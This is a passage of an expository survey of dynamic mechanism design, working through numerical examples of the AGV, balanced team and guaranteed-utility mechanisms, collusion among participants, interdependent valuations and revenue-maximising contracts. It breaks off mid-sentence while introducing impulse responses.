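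In an example from Csóka (2026), *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, Eve, Finn and Gita must decide whether to build a road past their houses. Each either gains 10 or loses 6, with equal odds, and only that person knows which. The road is worth building if at least two of them gain. If it is built exactly when it is worth building, each has an expected gain of 3 before anyone reports.

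If Eve reports 10, the road is built unless Finn and Gita would both lose from it, and the two of them can together expect to gain 7. If she reports −6, it is built only if they would both gain, and they can together expect 5. The average is 6, so Eve receives 1 for reporting 10 and pays 1 for reporting −6. Finn and Gita split the payment to her or the payment from her. The same rule applies to each of their reports, with the other two people splitting the payment.

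Eve's report affects the decision and her own incentive payment, which equals what the others can expect to gain or lose from that decision. Her share of Finn's and Gita's incentive payments depends only on what they report. So she wants whatever is best for all three on average, and honesty is her best choice as long as she expects the others to be honest and has no information about their types. With these numbers, a majority vote without money would do equally well because there are only two types to report, but payments matter when people can gain or lose many different amounts.

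The AGV mechanism does not guarantee that people want to take part. Suppose Eve already knows that she would lose 6 if the road were built. There is a one-in-four chance that they build it, so she expects to lose 1.5 from the road, and she also pays 1. She would rather nobody had proposed the road. Athey and Segal point out that in some well-known one-time problems, no efficient mechanism with a balanced budget can keep participation voluntary.

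### A trade that reveals the seller's cost

The AGV payment relies on each participant knowing no more about the others than the designer assumed at the start. Athey and Segal show how this fails when a seller and a buyer trade some quantity of a good on each of two days. Producing x units in a day costs the seller ½cx², where c is drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 and only the seller knows it. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer on day one and v on day two. She learns v overnight, and it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

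The efficient quantities are 1/c on day one and v/c on day two. The buyer can therefore work out the seller's cost c from the quantity traded on day one, even if the mechanism hides the seller's report from her.

Suppose the designer uses AGV payments. If the buyer reports b, the seller's cost on day two is b²/(2c), and she must pay the average of this over all possible values of c. The average of 1/c is ln 2, or about 0.693, so she pays 0.347b². (She also pays the average cost of the first day's trade, which her report cannot change.) Since she knows c, she chooses b to maximise

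v × b/c − (ln 2) b²/2,

and the best report is b = v/(c ln 2).

If the seller's cost is 2, the buyer reports about 0.72 of her true value. The seller then produces so little that a report of b imposes a cost of only 0.25b² on him, but she pays 0.347b². If his cost is 1, the same report imposes a cost of 0.5b² and she still pays 0.347b², so she reports 1.44 times her true value, capped at 1. She reports truthfully only if his cost is about 1.44.

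These lies are contingent deviations, because the buyer chooses them after seeing the first day's trade. The designer has to rule them out no matter what a participant might have learned from earlier dates. According to Athey and Segal, most earlier work on dynamic mechanisms avoided the problem by studying one informed participant, a crowd so large that its average is predictable, or types that are unrelated from one date to the next.

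The obvious repair is to charge the buyer for the seller's actual cost, now that he has reported it. She then pays (1 + b²)/(2ĉ) for the two days, where ĉ is his report, and honesty is best for her whatever ĉ is. But if the money goes to the seller, his own report now decides how much he receives. His AGV payment is the buyer's expected benefit from trading, which is 4/(3ĉ). The buyer's payment adds an average of 2/(3ĉ), and the real cost of producing the larger or smaller quantities is 2c/(3ĉ²). His total is therefore

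2/ĉ − 2c/(3ĉ²),

which is largest at ĉ = 2c/3. He reports two thirds of his true cost, but never less than 1, so every seller with a cost below 1.5 reports 1. Understating his cost raises the quantities, and the reported cost of the whole trade, which the buyer reimburses, rises with them. The prose of the article published in 2013 describes both the buyer's and the seller's lies the other way round, but the algebra of the example gives these directions.

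### Paying only for changes in what others expect

Athey and Segal's solution, the balanced team mechanism, charges the buyer only for the change her report makes in the seller's expected cost. Before she reports, the seller's expected cost on day two is 1/(6ĉ). Her report of b changes it to b²/(2ĉ), so she pays b²/(2ĉ) − 1/(6ĉ). If ĉ is 2, she pays 1/6 for reporting 1 and receives 1/12 for reporting 0.

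The subtracted part does not depend on the buyer's report, so honesty is still best for her whatever the seller's cost is. If she is honest, the seller's report changes the size of her payments but not their average, which is now zero because b² averages 1/3. His expected payoff is then 4/(3ĉ) − 2c/(3ĉ²), less a constant, and this is largest when ĉ = c.

In general, at each date the designer pays participant i

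γᵢ = Σ over j ≠ i of [ Vⱼ(i's new report, the others' previous reports) − Vⱼ(everyone's previous reports) ]

where Vⱼ is what participant j can expect from now on if everyone is honest and the designer follows the efficient plan. The others pay γᵢ in equal shares. The earlier forecast already averages over everything that i might learn next, so an honest participant's reports change it by zero on average, whatever the others have reported.

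Participant i also cannot profit by lying today and being honest later. Suppose a false report raises the forecast for the others by 5 without helping them. Participant i collects 5 today. At the next date, the designer measures the change from the inflated forecast, so an honest report then costs i 5 on average. If the lie leads to a decision that does affect the others, i receives their gain or bears their loss in full. As in the pivot mechanism, each participant therefore wants the plan with the highest total value.

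Ann and Ben can use this mechanism to run their machine without an owner. Ann takes the first day, as before. Before she reports on day two, Ben expects 3 from that day. If she reports 10, he gets nothing, so she pays him 3. If she reports 0, he gets a day worth 6, so he pays her 3. She gains by claiming the machine only if it is worth more than 6 to her, as efficiency requires. Over the two days Ann expects 10 and Ben 3, and they keep the whole 13 between them. If they think this is unfair, Ann can pay Ben a fixed sum at the start without affecting later incentives.

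The proof needs stronger assumptions than the pivot mechanism does. Types must still evolve independently, and a participant must also know nothing about the others beyond what everyone knows. If Ben had seen Ann struggle with the machine on day one, he could predict her report, and the payment he expected would no longer average zero.

As in the AGV mechanism, some participants may prefer to leave, but repetition can ease this problem. Athey and Segal study relationships that have no last date and in which today's private information has little effect on the distant future. In this setting, as participants become more patient, the value of continuing to cooperate grows while the payments stay within fixed bounds. Sufficiently patient participants would then stay in at every date without a court to enforce the rules, because anyone caught cheating loses the relationship.

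### How two participants can exploit equal shares

Honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the balanced team mechanism, but other strategies can be more attractive when there are three or more participants. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) gives an example with Blue, Red and Green. In the last round, Blue and Red each turn out to be high or low, and the group decides whether to go ahead with a project. The project gives each of them 4 if high and 1 if low, and costs Green 6, so it is worthwhile only if both are high. In every earlier round, Blue and Red report their current chances of ending up high.

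If both end up high, the project goes ahead, and the people other than Blue together lose 2. So Blue pays 2 times Red's last reported chance of ending up high for each unit by which he raises his own, and he receives money at the same rate if he lowers it. The same rule applies to Red, using Blue's last report.

Suppose both report 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. They buy when the price is 0 and sell when it is 2. In each even round, each receives 2 and pays half of the 2 that the other receives, so each gains 1 and Green loses 2. With many bystanders sharing the payments, the two gain almost 2 each.

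Red and Blue do not even need to agree on this plan. After Red reports 0, Blue can raise his own report. If Red was honest, Red's chance will stay at 0 and Blue loses nothing. If Red was lying and raises his report again, Blue profits. Honesty is therefore a weakly dominated strategy for Blue, which means that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Red can reason the same way about Blue.

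Game theorists sometimes predict behaviour by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies. In some settings with three or more people, this process removes every efficient outcome from the balanced team mechanism, even if only one plan is efficient. Csóka, Liu and colleagues show in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* that it can also leave the dynamic pivot mechanism with only inefficient equilibria. But in the AGV mechanism for one-time decisions, honesty always survives the process if every combination of types has a single best decision.

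The process is a debatable test, partly because its result can depend on the order of removal, although Csóka reports that the example against the pivot mechanism works in any order. Honesty also remains an equilibrium in all these cases. A more worrying point in the 2021 paper is that a small doubt can upset honesty. Honest reporting in the example depends on Blue believing that Red's last report is exactly right. If there is even a tiny chance that Blue expects something slightly different, Red and Blue swing between high and low reports in every equilibrium. People who can talk to each other, or show each other their past messages, would easily create such a chance.

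### Collusion over the road

Even with a one-time decision, Eve and Finn can gain by lying together. Suppose Eve would lose 6 from the road and Finn would gain 10, and they tell each other so. Both then report 10, while Gita reports honestly. If Gita reports −6, honest reports from Eve and Finn would mean no road, and they would receive 1 in total from the AGV payments. By lying, they get the road built, which is worth 4 to them together, and receive 2 in payments, for a total of 6. If Gita reports 10, the road is built either way, and lying raises their total from 3 to 4.

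On average, the lie costs Eve 1 and gains Finn 4, so both are better off if Finn pays her any amount between 1 and 4. Csóka and three co-authors have also found an example in which both colluders gain without any side payment.

VCG payments have the same weakness. Suppose three neighbours need a well that costs 100 to dig, and two of them each report that it is worth 100 to them. The well is then worth digging whichever neighbour's report is left out, so none of them changes the decision and none of them pays. Someone else has to cover the full cost.

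### The guaranteed-utility mechanism

In the balanced team mechanism, a participant's share of the bill for a report doesn't depend on how that report affects her. Green paid as much as Red did for changes in Blue's report, though they had opposite interests in the project. The guaranteed-utility mechanism of Csóka and colleagues corrects this with two changes. The designer processes reports one at a time and measures the effect of each given the reports already processed. Each person also settles separately with everyone whose prospects her report changes. For example, Finn pays Eve 2 if her report makes him better off by 2, and she pays him 2 if it makes him worse off by 2.

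Suppose Eve and Finn both report −6 and Gita reports 10, and the designer processes them in that order. Each starts with an expected payoff of 3.

- Eve's report lowers what Finn and Gita can each expect from 3 to 2.5, so she pays each of them 0.5.
- Finn's report means that the road will not go ahead. Eve's prospects improve from −1.5 to 0, so she pays him 1.5. Gita's fall from 2.5 to 0, so he pays her 2.5.
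- Gita's report changes nothing, so no money moves.

Eve ends up paying 2.5 and Finn 0.5, and Gita receives 3. The designer can also average the payments over all possible orders, so that it does not matter who comes first.

An honest participant can expect 3 whatever the others do. The money she has received so far plus the designer's current forecast of what she will get from the decision starts at 3. When someone else reports, her forecast changes, but an equal and opposite payment cancels the change. When she reports honestly, her forecast may rise or fall, but on average it stays the same. Her total at the end therefore also averages 3. Under AGV payments, an honest participant gets an average of 5 if the other two reports differ and 1 if they are the same, so two colluders can keep her average at 1 by coordinating their reports.

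The guarantees also rule out profitable collusion. The road is worth at most 9 on average to the three together. If Gita is honest, she gets at least 3, so Eve and Finn can get at most 6 between them, which they can expect by being honest. The table shows the pair's total if they repeat their earlier lie under the averaged version of the payments.

| Payments | Gita's report | Eve and Finn's total if honest | Their total if both report 10 |
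|---|---|---|---|
| AGV | −6 | 1 | 6 |
| AGV | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Guaranteed-utility | −6 | 3 | 2 |
| Guaranteed-utility | 10 | 5 | 4 |

By the same reasoning, everyone gets exactly 3 in every equilibrium, because each player can guarantee herself 3 and these guarantees add up to the whole 9. The designer therefore does not have to worry about which equilibrium people will play. *Guaranteed Payoff Equilibrium* defines the general concept, in which each player has a strategy that secures some payoff against anything the others do, and these payoffs add up to the highest total available. Honesty need not be a dominant strategy in such an equilibrium. For example, if Finn and Gita always reported −6, Eve would do better to report 10 whatever her type, and collect 6.

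In the example with Blue and Red, the new rule removes the profit from swinging reports. Under the averaged version, each one's price depends on the average of the other's old and new reports. If both alternate between 0 and 1, they always buy and sell at a price of 1, so they gain nothing.

The mechanism also works if participants take hidden actions or learn the others' past types, but each participant must be able to keep new information private until reporting it. If Finn learned Eve's type before she did, he could tailor his report to it, and her average would no longer be protected from his choice. The guarantee also applies only before people learn their types. Once Eve knows that the road would cost her 6, she expects to lose 2.5 under these payments, the same as under AGV.

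### When the designer does not know the starting types

Both the balanced team and guaranteed-utility mechanisms measure changes from a starting forecast, so the designer must know everyone's initial type. In Ann and Ben's case, the designer must know that Ann has a 50 percent chance of valuing the machine at 10. Suppose the designer asks Ann for this probability and believes her answer. If she claims 90 percent, Ben's forecast for day two falls from 3 to 0.6. She then pays him 0.6 if she turns out to want the machine, and he pays her 5.4 if she doesn't. Her expected payoff on day two rises from 5 to 7.4.

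Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes this assumption by guaranteeing participants less. Participants first report their initial types, including the probabilities of their future values, and the designer then runs the guaranteed-utility mechanism on those reports. Fixed payments adjust the starting points so that each honest participant can count on a "fair floor", which is what she could expect from the efficient plan if everyone else had her initial type.

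Suppose three people compete for one item. The first will value it between 2 and 14 and the second between 5 and 11, with all values in each range equally likely, and the third will value it at exactly 8. Their floors are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, which add up to 9.5. Giving the item to whoever values it most is worth about 9.94 on average, which covers the floors and leaves 0.44. Csóka proves that such floors can always be covered in this kind of problem. The designer may divide the remainder in any way, and the best way to divide it is an open question.

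Csóka does not claim that people will report their initial types truthfully. They may do better by misreporting, but honest reporting guarantees each of them a minimum payoff, so they get at least that much in any equilibrium. This sets a lower bound on the total payoff, which can still be less than the efficient total.

The size of the shortfall is clearest when a group shares one item over many rounds, without money, and each person is entitled to a set share of the rounds. No allocation that respects the shares could then give every person more than 1.147 times their floor, so the floors are within a factor of 1/1.147, or 0.872, of the best that everyone could have at once. Without fixed shares the factor is 0.779, compared with 0.632 from an earlier bound. These factors do not measure how close the group gets to the highest possible total. An allocation that heavily favours one person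 may have a much higher total, but then at least one other person does worse.

The guarantees without money also take a long time to become useful. The designer keeps accounts in artificial currency and excludes anyone who overspends, so each person loses something to the risk of exclusion. For the first person above, the guaranteed total over T rounds is 3.67T − 10.26√T ln T − 13.25. The loss is about 61 percent of the floor over 1,000 rounds and about 4 percent over a million. Csóka conjectures that better techniques could reduce it to the order of ln T. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) reaches the same floors with a fixed rule in which people bid credits and winners pay their bids. Nobody has to report probabilities, but the factor is the weaker 1.283.

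If money is available and an employer is hiring a team, the designer can instead let candidates compete. In Csóka's tendering version, each candidate offers a contract that states what they must be paid after every possible course of events. The employer then picks the offers and plan that maximize the payoff she can guarantee even if everyone she hires colludes against her. Csóka has proved this fully efficient only under perfect competition or when the candidates know each other's initial types. Otherwise, candidates have the usual reason to ask for more than they need.

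### What the pivot and team mechanisms still offer

| | Dynamic pivot | Balanced team | Guaranteed-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best | given any current types of the others, if they are honest | on average, if the others are honest | as a guarantee of a fixed average payoff |
| Payments sum to zero | no | yes | yes |
| Safe against collusion | no | only with two participants | yes |
| Participants may take hidden actions | no | yes | yes |
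| Participants may learn others' past types | yes | no | yes |
| Designer must know the starting types | no | yes | yes |

The pivot mechanism is easiest to justify when someone is entitled to the money it collects, as when a government leases out a licence, because its failure to balance the budget is then not a drawback. In the model of Bergemann and Välimäki, it also keeps participation voluntary at every date, which the other two mechanisms do not guarantee. Its main weakness is that participants can collude, so it suits settings where they compete and cannot easily pay each other on the side.

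For two parties, such as a supplier and its customer, the balanced team mechanism is no worse than its successor. With only one other person, equal shares and separate settlements are the same, and the person whose prospects a report changes pays for the change. Csóka confirms that every two-person mechanism of this kind guarantees each side its expected payoff, and that the two mechanisms make identical payments in Athey and Segal's trade. The seller in that trade could gain by lying about his cost only if the buyer also lied and her lies reduced her own payoff by at least as much as he gained.

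## Handling information that affects other participants' values

The dynamic pivot and balanced team mechanisms both require private values. When values are interdependent, a participant's report changes the designer's estimate of what a decision is worth to the others, which in turn changes her own payment.

*Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations* (Liu, 2018) gives an example in which two oil companies, here called Alto and Brio, compete for a licence to drill a field that holds either 4 or 6 units of oil. Alto earns 2 per unit and has a fixed cost of 1. Brio earns 3 per unit and has a fixed cost of 6. Only Alto has tested the field.

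| Oil in the field | Worth to Alto | Worth to Brio | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Alto |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | Brio |

Suppose the seller uses VCG payments and the field holds 6 units. If Alto honestly reports 6, Brio gets the licence and Alto gets nothing. If Alto reports 4 instead, it gets the licence and pays for Brio's loss, which the seller calculates as 6 based on Alto's report, so Alto gains 5.

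No other payments based on Alto's report would work either. Let D be the extra amount Alto pays if it reports 4 and gets the licence. With 4 units of oil, Alto must prefer to get the licence, so D can be at most 7. With 6 units, it must prefer to give the licence up, so D must be at least 11. No D meets both conditions, because more oil makes the field worth more to Alto, while efficiency requires Alto to have it only when there is less oil.

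If Brio had done the test instead, a price of 11 would solve the problem, because Brio would pay it for 6 units but not for 4. In general, a participant's information must affect its own payoff more than its rivals' payoffs, which economists call the single-crossing condition.

When each bidder's signal affects her own value more than her rivals' values, the generalised VCG payment can handle several informed bidders. Suppose two bidders have signals of 8 and 6, and each values a good at her own signal plus half of her rival's. The good is worth 11 to the first and 10 to the second. The ordinary VCG payment of 10 includes half of the winner's own report, so she could cut it to just over 9 by reporting slightly more than 6. The generalised VCG payment is the good's value to her if her signal equalled her rival's, which is 6 + 3 = 9 for any winning report.

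Honest reporting is still not a dominant strategy. If the second bidder reports 7.9, the price becomes 11.85, and the first bidder would do better to lose. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* also shows that the generalised mechanism has many equilibria, many of them inefficient, and gives conditions under which repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves only the efficient one.

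Learning can create interdependence even when values are private. Liu credits this point to a 2009 paper by Alex Gershkov and Benny Moldovanu. Suppose an airline does not know how much travellers will pay for its last seat. If an early buyer reports a high value, the airline will expect later buyers to pay more and may hold the seat for them. Gershkov and Moldovanu found that efficiency is possible in their model if all payments can wait until the last date.

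### Information with more than one part

Single crossing is a plausible condition when each participant knows one number, but companies usually know several things, such as the amount of oil and their own costs. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) gives an example in which a field with q units of oil is worth 2q − c to one company and q to another. Only the first company knows q and its fixed cost c, and it should get the field if q exceeds c.

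We again call the companies Alto and Brio. If q is 1.1 and c is 1.0, the field is worth 1.2 to Alto and 1.1 to Brio, so Alto should have it. If q is 1.9 and c is 2.0, the field is worth 1.8 to Alto and 1.9 to Brio, so Brio should have it. But Alto would pay any price in the second case that it would pay in the first, because its choice depends only on 2q − c, but the efficient choice depends on q − c.

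Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that this is the normal case. An efficient mechanism can be truthful only if any two pieces of a participant's information trade off against each other at the same rate in her own payoff as in the total value. For Alto, one more unit of oil makes up for an extra cost of 2 in its own payoff, but only 1 in the comparison between the companies. The rates agree when values are private or when each piece of information affects everyone equally, and otherwise only by coincidence.

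The theorem assumes that participants' signals are statistically independent and that at least one participant has information with two or more parts. It is otherwise strong, since it holds even if the mechanism only has to be Bayesian truthful and the designer can run any deficit. In an earlier version of the paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) add that full efficiency can be impossible even when participants' information only slightly affects each other's values.

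The theorem does not quantify the lost value, which can be small. Suppose q is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and c anywhere between 0 and 2. The seller can offer Alto the field for 4/3 and give it to Brio if Alto refuses. The average total value is then 2.074, compared with 2.083 under the efficient rule.

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, study the stricter requirement that honest reporting be best for each participant whatever the others' types turn out to be. They show that when values are interdependent and private information is multidimensional, the only deterministic rules that generally meet this requirement choose the same outcome whatever people report. The result excludes every other deterministic rule, including inefficient ones. Correlation between participants' signals does not help, because the requirement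 does not depend on their beliefs.

Bikhchandani (2006) points out in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that this result also requires that, for any two outcomes, at least two participants care which one happens. An ordinary auction does not meet this condition, because a buyer who does not get the good has no reason to care whether a rival gets it or nobody does.

Bikhchandani's mechanism sets each buyer's price using only the other buyers' reports. Suppose each of two buyers knows a private part and a common part of her value, both between 0 and 10. Each values the good at the sum of her own two parts plus half of her rival's common part. If the first buyer has 9 and 8 and the second has 5 and 6, the good is worth 20 to the first and 15 to the second. Each buyer's price is what the good would be worth to her rival if her own common part were 10. The first buyer's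 price is 16, so she buys. The second's is 22, so she declines. If the second buyer had 9 and 7 instead, the values would be 20.5 and 20 and the prices 21 and 22, so the good would go unsold. The mechanism never sells to the buyer who values the good less, but it can leave the good unsold when the two values are close.

### Testing today's report against tomorrow's

When decisions repeat, the designer can check a participant's report against evidence that arrives later. Suppose a participant reports that her information is good, and tomorrow another participant will report a signal that agrees with the truth 80 percent of the time. The designer pays the first participant 1 if tomorrow's signal is good and charges her 4 if it is bad. Her expected payment is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 if she was honest and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 if she lied. These payments cost an honest participant nothing on average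 and deter any lie that would gain her less than 3.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that such bets can restore efficiency in a single round when participants have correlated signals and report simultaneously. Liu uses the correlation between signals at one date and the next. Suppose the seller in the original example offers a second licence for the field next door, which only Brio has tested. The two fields hold the same amount of oil three times out of four. If Alto gives up the first licence, it receives a payment after the second auction, which is 4.5 if Brio reports 4 units and 14.5 if Brio reports 6.

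With 6 units in the first field, Alto expects 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.75 × 14.5 = 12 for giving it up, which is more than the 11 it would earn by drilling. With 4 units it expects 7 either way, so honesty is optimal but no better than lying. Payments of 3 and 15 would make honesty strictly better. Alto would then expect 6 for giving up the licence with 4 units and 12 with 6, which is what the field is worth to Brio in each case. Brio has no reason to misreport, because the payment to Alto does not affect Brio's profit.

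The general mechanism works the same way. If the designer takes decision x today, it pays participant i an amount rᵢ tomorrow, which depends on the others' new reports and satisfies

δ E[ rᵢ(θ′₋ᵢ) | x, θ ] = Σ over j ≠ i of vⱼ(x, θ)

Here θ is everyone's true information today and θ′₋ᵢ is the others' information tomorrow. On average, the participant receives what the others gained today, so she wants the efficient decision for the same reason as in the pivot mechanism. Her report does not affect what she pays today, and the mechanism is periodic ex post truthful. This is possible despite the 2006 theorem because the payment averages over signals that nobody has yet received. Liu also constructs a version whose payments sum to zero.

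Bets within a single date are easier to exploit. In a variation on the example, Brio has a clue about the first field, and Alto privately learns beforehand whether that clue will probably match or contradict Alto's own finding. To set the right bets, the seller has to ask Alto which it expects. If Alto expects a contradiction, it can claim to expect a match and then report the opposite of its finding. Alto then breaks even if the field holds 4 units and gains 4 if the field holds 6, whereas honesty would earn it nothing in either case. Neither company can exploit the link between the two fields this way, because neither has private information about it.

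Correlation alone is not enough to deter false reports. Suppose Alto's test can be poor, average or good, and the chances that Brio will find a rich field are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Any bet that breaks even at 0.5 must also break even or better at 0.2 or at 0.8, so it cannot deter Alto from claiming an average result both when the test is poor and when it is good. Liu therefore requires that the forecast from each signal not be a weighted average of the forecasts from the participant's other signals. This usually holds if the others' signals tomorrow can take at least as many combinations as the participant's signal today can take values. A somewhat stronger condition allows payments that depend on a participant's report only through the decision it leads to.

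Such payments can be added to a familiar auction. Suppose each of two bidders values a good at her own signal plus twice her rival's. With signals of 3 and 5, the good is worth 13 to the first bidder and 11 to the second, so the bidder with the lower signal should win, and no standard auction is efficient. In Liu's auction, each bidder bids three times her signal, and the lowest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid of 15. The next day, the winner also pays four times the change in her rival's signal, adjusted for discounting, or receives money if it falls. If the rival's new signal is expected to equal the mean of today's two signals, it falls from 5 to 4 on average, and the winner gets back 4. Her average net price is then 11, the value of the good to her rival.

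### When information evolves independently

If the first field revealed nothing about the second, Brio's later report could not be used to check Alto's earlier one. Liu treats this case separately and gets a more limited result. It requires each participant's information to be a single number at each date, and a dynamic version of single crossing must hold. The payments extend the generalised VCG payment over time, and with private values they reduce to the dynamic pivot mechanism.

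In many real cases, only part of a participant's information helps predict what others will learn. A company's oil estimate may help predict what others will find, while its costs do not. Liu's correlation conditions then fail, because two companies with the same oil estimate but different costs make the same forecast. If the company's profit is the sum of separate oil and cost terms, the designer can still combine the two kinds of payment, testing the oil estimate against later reports and using dynamic VCG payments for the costs.

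### Paying on realised values

A participant's own payoff can also serve as evidence. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, points out that the impossibility results implicitly assume that participants cannot observe what a decision turned out to be worth to them. If they can, the designer can make the decision first, ask participants for their realised values, and then settle the payments.

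In the first oil example, the seller asks Alto how much oil there is and gives the licence to Brio if Alto reports 6. Brio drills and reports its profit before payments, and the seller pays Alto that amount. If the field holds 6 units, Alto gets 12 for giving up the licence, compared with 11 for drilling. If the field holds 4, Alto would get only 6 for giving up the licence, compared with 7 for drilling. The seller can recover the money by charging Brio the 12 that Alto's report implied. Paying Alto this way also solves the problem with two-part information, because Alto compares 2q − c with q, as efficiency requires. The method needs neither single crossing nor correlated signals.

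The second report is the weak point. Brio's payment does not depend on the profit it reports, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Liu notes that if reporting takes any effort, participants would rather leave. Brio could also overstate its profit in return for a share of what Alto receives.

Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources*, extend the scheme to repeated decisions, assuming that people tell the truth when they are indifferent. In a later version, *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015) drop this assumption by adding a penalty. At each date, participant i receives

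Σ over j ≠ i of v̂ⱼ + δ E[ W₋ᵢ(θ′) | θ̂, x* ] − W₋ᵢ(θ̂) − ( v̂ᵢ − vᵢ(x*, θ̂) )²

where θ̂ stands for the types people reported before the decision and v̂ for the values they reported after it. The first three terms are the dynamic pivot payment, with the others' realised values in place of values calculated from reported types. The last term is the square of the gap between the value i reports and the value that everyone's earlier reports implied.

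The mechanism requires that types evolve independently and that the designer's decision be a choice of which participants to include. Each included participant's value depends only on the types of those included, and anyone left out gets zero. Without a restriction like this, W₋ᵢ could depend on i's own report. The mechanism also keeps participation voluntary at every date.

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty creates a new difficulty. One of their applications is a hospital that hires outside experts to read scans. Suppose a skilled reader is worth 10 to the hospital and an unskilled one 2, and the work costs either reader 4. An unskilled reader claims to be skilled and gets the job. If the hospital truthfully reports a value of 2, it pays a penalty of 64, so it reports 10 instead. The reader then receives 10, for a profit of 6. Nath and colleagues therefore assume that the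 designer keeps the first reports secret. Secrecy would not help here, because the hospital can infer the reader's claim from the hiring. The penalty would also punish honest participants if luck affected their results.

The designer may not need to ask for realised values. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) assumes that the designer obtains its own estimate of the unknown facts between the decision and the final payments. A meter on Brio's well would provide such an estimate.

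Using realised values does not guarantee that people will want to take part, either. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives a simple example of trade between two parties in which a two-stage mechanism of Mezzetti's kind is efficient and truthful but never makes both willing to take part.

### What contingent payments demand

Payments that depend on the next period's reports cannot ensure truthful reporting in the final period, because no reports follow it. Liu therefore assumes that participants would report truthfully if the final decision were the only one, which in practice requires single-number signals and single crossing. The second oil auction meets these conditions, since Brio's information matters more to Brio than to Alto. When they fail, the designer can fix the final decision in advance and lose efficiency only there, which matters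 little in a long relationship. Some payments may also fall due after a participant has left.

Deterring lies takes larger bets when participants' signals are less correlated. In the earlier example, signals agreed 80 percent of the time, and a reward of 1 and a charge of 4 gave a liar an expected loss of 3. If signals agree only 55 percent of the time, the same expected loss requires a reward of 13.5 and a charge of 16.5, and an honest participant has a 45 percent chance of paying that charge. Someone who dislikes risk would want compensation for taking the bet, and someone short of cash could not pay the charge.

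Using rewards alone is expensive. Suppose a participant would gain 3 by lying, and signals agree 80 percent of the time. The designer can deter the lie by paying 5 whenever the later signal matches the report. Lying then cuts the expected reward from 4 to 1, and the designer pays an average of 4 for each honest report. If signals agree only 55 percent of the time, the reward has to be 30 and the average payment is 16.5. McLean and Postlewaite show that small extra payments are enough when each participant is "informationally small", roughly meaning that her information adds little to what the others already know together.

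The designer must also know the probabilities, and the participants must agree with them. How much error a mechanism can tolerate depends on its margins. The seller assumed that the two fields match three quarters of the time, but with payments of 3 and 15, Alto remains honest as long as they match at least two thirds of the time. With Liu's payments of 4.5 and 14.5, any figure below three quarters gives Alto a reason to lie when there are 4 units. If signals can take any value in a range, small lies bring small gains and the margins disappear. Under conditions like those for the finite case, Liu can then ensure only that a lie gains very little. Exact truthfulness requires a stronger correlation condition and payments that may depend on all the others' future reports.

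Liu also assumes that participants cannot collude or default, and warns against taking the result too literally. If the relationship never ends and the correlation condition holds, payments of this kind can make honesty a best reply under any decision rule, no matter how much it favours the designer. Liu calls such results "somewhat unrealistic" and suggests they may point to limitations of the theory.

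## Maximising revenue and checking that truth-telling survives

The mechanisms so far maximise total value, so their designers know which decision they want for each set of types and only have to find payments that keep people honest. A seller who wants to maximise revenue has to find the decisions too. It can often earn more by refusing some sales that would create value, but it can only do so in ways that still lead buyers to report honestly. In the rest of this section, the seller can commit on the first day to a contract for the whole relationship, which many real sellers cannot do.

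### The rent for private information

A software company can supply its product at no cost. Iris wants to use it for one day, and only she knows her value for that day, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of p, she buys with probability 1 − p, so the company earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, where the company earns 0.25 on average, although the software is worth 0.5 to Iris on average. If her value is 0.8, she pays 0.5 and gains 0.3. Economists call this gain an information rent because it comes from knowing something the company does not.

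The company cannot avoid paying it. Let q(θ) be the quantity, or the chance of a sale, that the company assigns to a buyer who reports θ. If Iris's value is slightly higher than θ, say by 0.01, she can report θ, get the same treatment for the same money, and enjoy it more by 0.01 × q(θ). Her payoff under any truthful rule must therefore rise with her value at the rate q(θ). Selling to a buyer of type θ raises the rent of every type above θ. The virtual value subtracts this cost:

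θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the probability that the buyer's value is below θ, and f(θ) is the density at θ. For Iris, the virtual value is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of what it sells, minus any payoff it leaves to the lowest type. The company should therefore sell when the virtual value exceeds the cost of supply, which for Iris means when her value is above 0.5. Payments can make truthful reporting optimal for buyers under such a rule as long as a higher report never brings a smaller quantity.

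### What the buyer knows when she signs

Now suppose Iris may want the software on each of three days. She knows her value for day one when she signs the contract. Each later value is half the previous day's value, plus noise that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

David Baron and David Besanko solved the first problem of this kind in 1984, for a regulator who sets terms over two periods for a monopoly that privately knows its costs. Pascal Courty and Hao Li (2000) applied similar reasoning to tickets that people buy before they know how much they will want to travel. Marco Battaglini (2005) extended it to an unlimited number of periods for a buyer with two possible types, and Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes (2007) extended it to auctions with several bidders. *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) brought these cases into one theory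 for any number of periods and buyers.

Their central concept is the impulse response, written Iₜ, which measures how much a small change in the first type changes the type on day t if all the later noise stays the same. If Iris's first value were higher by 0.01, her second would be higher by 0.005 and her third by 0.0025, so the impulse responses are 1, ½ and ¼. For other transition rules they may depend on the types. The response of the second type to the first is then

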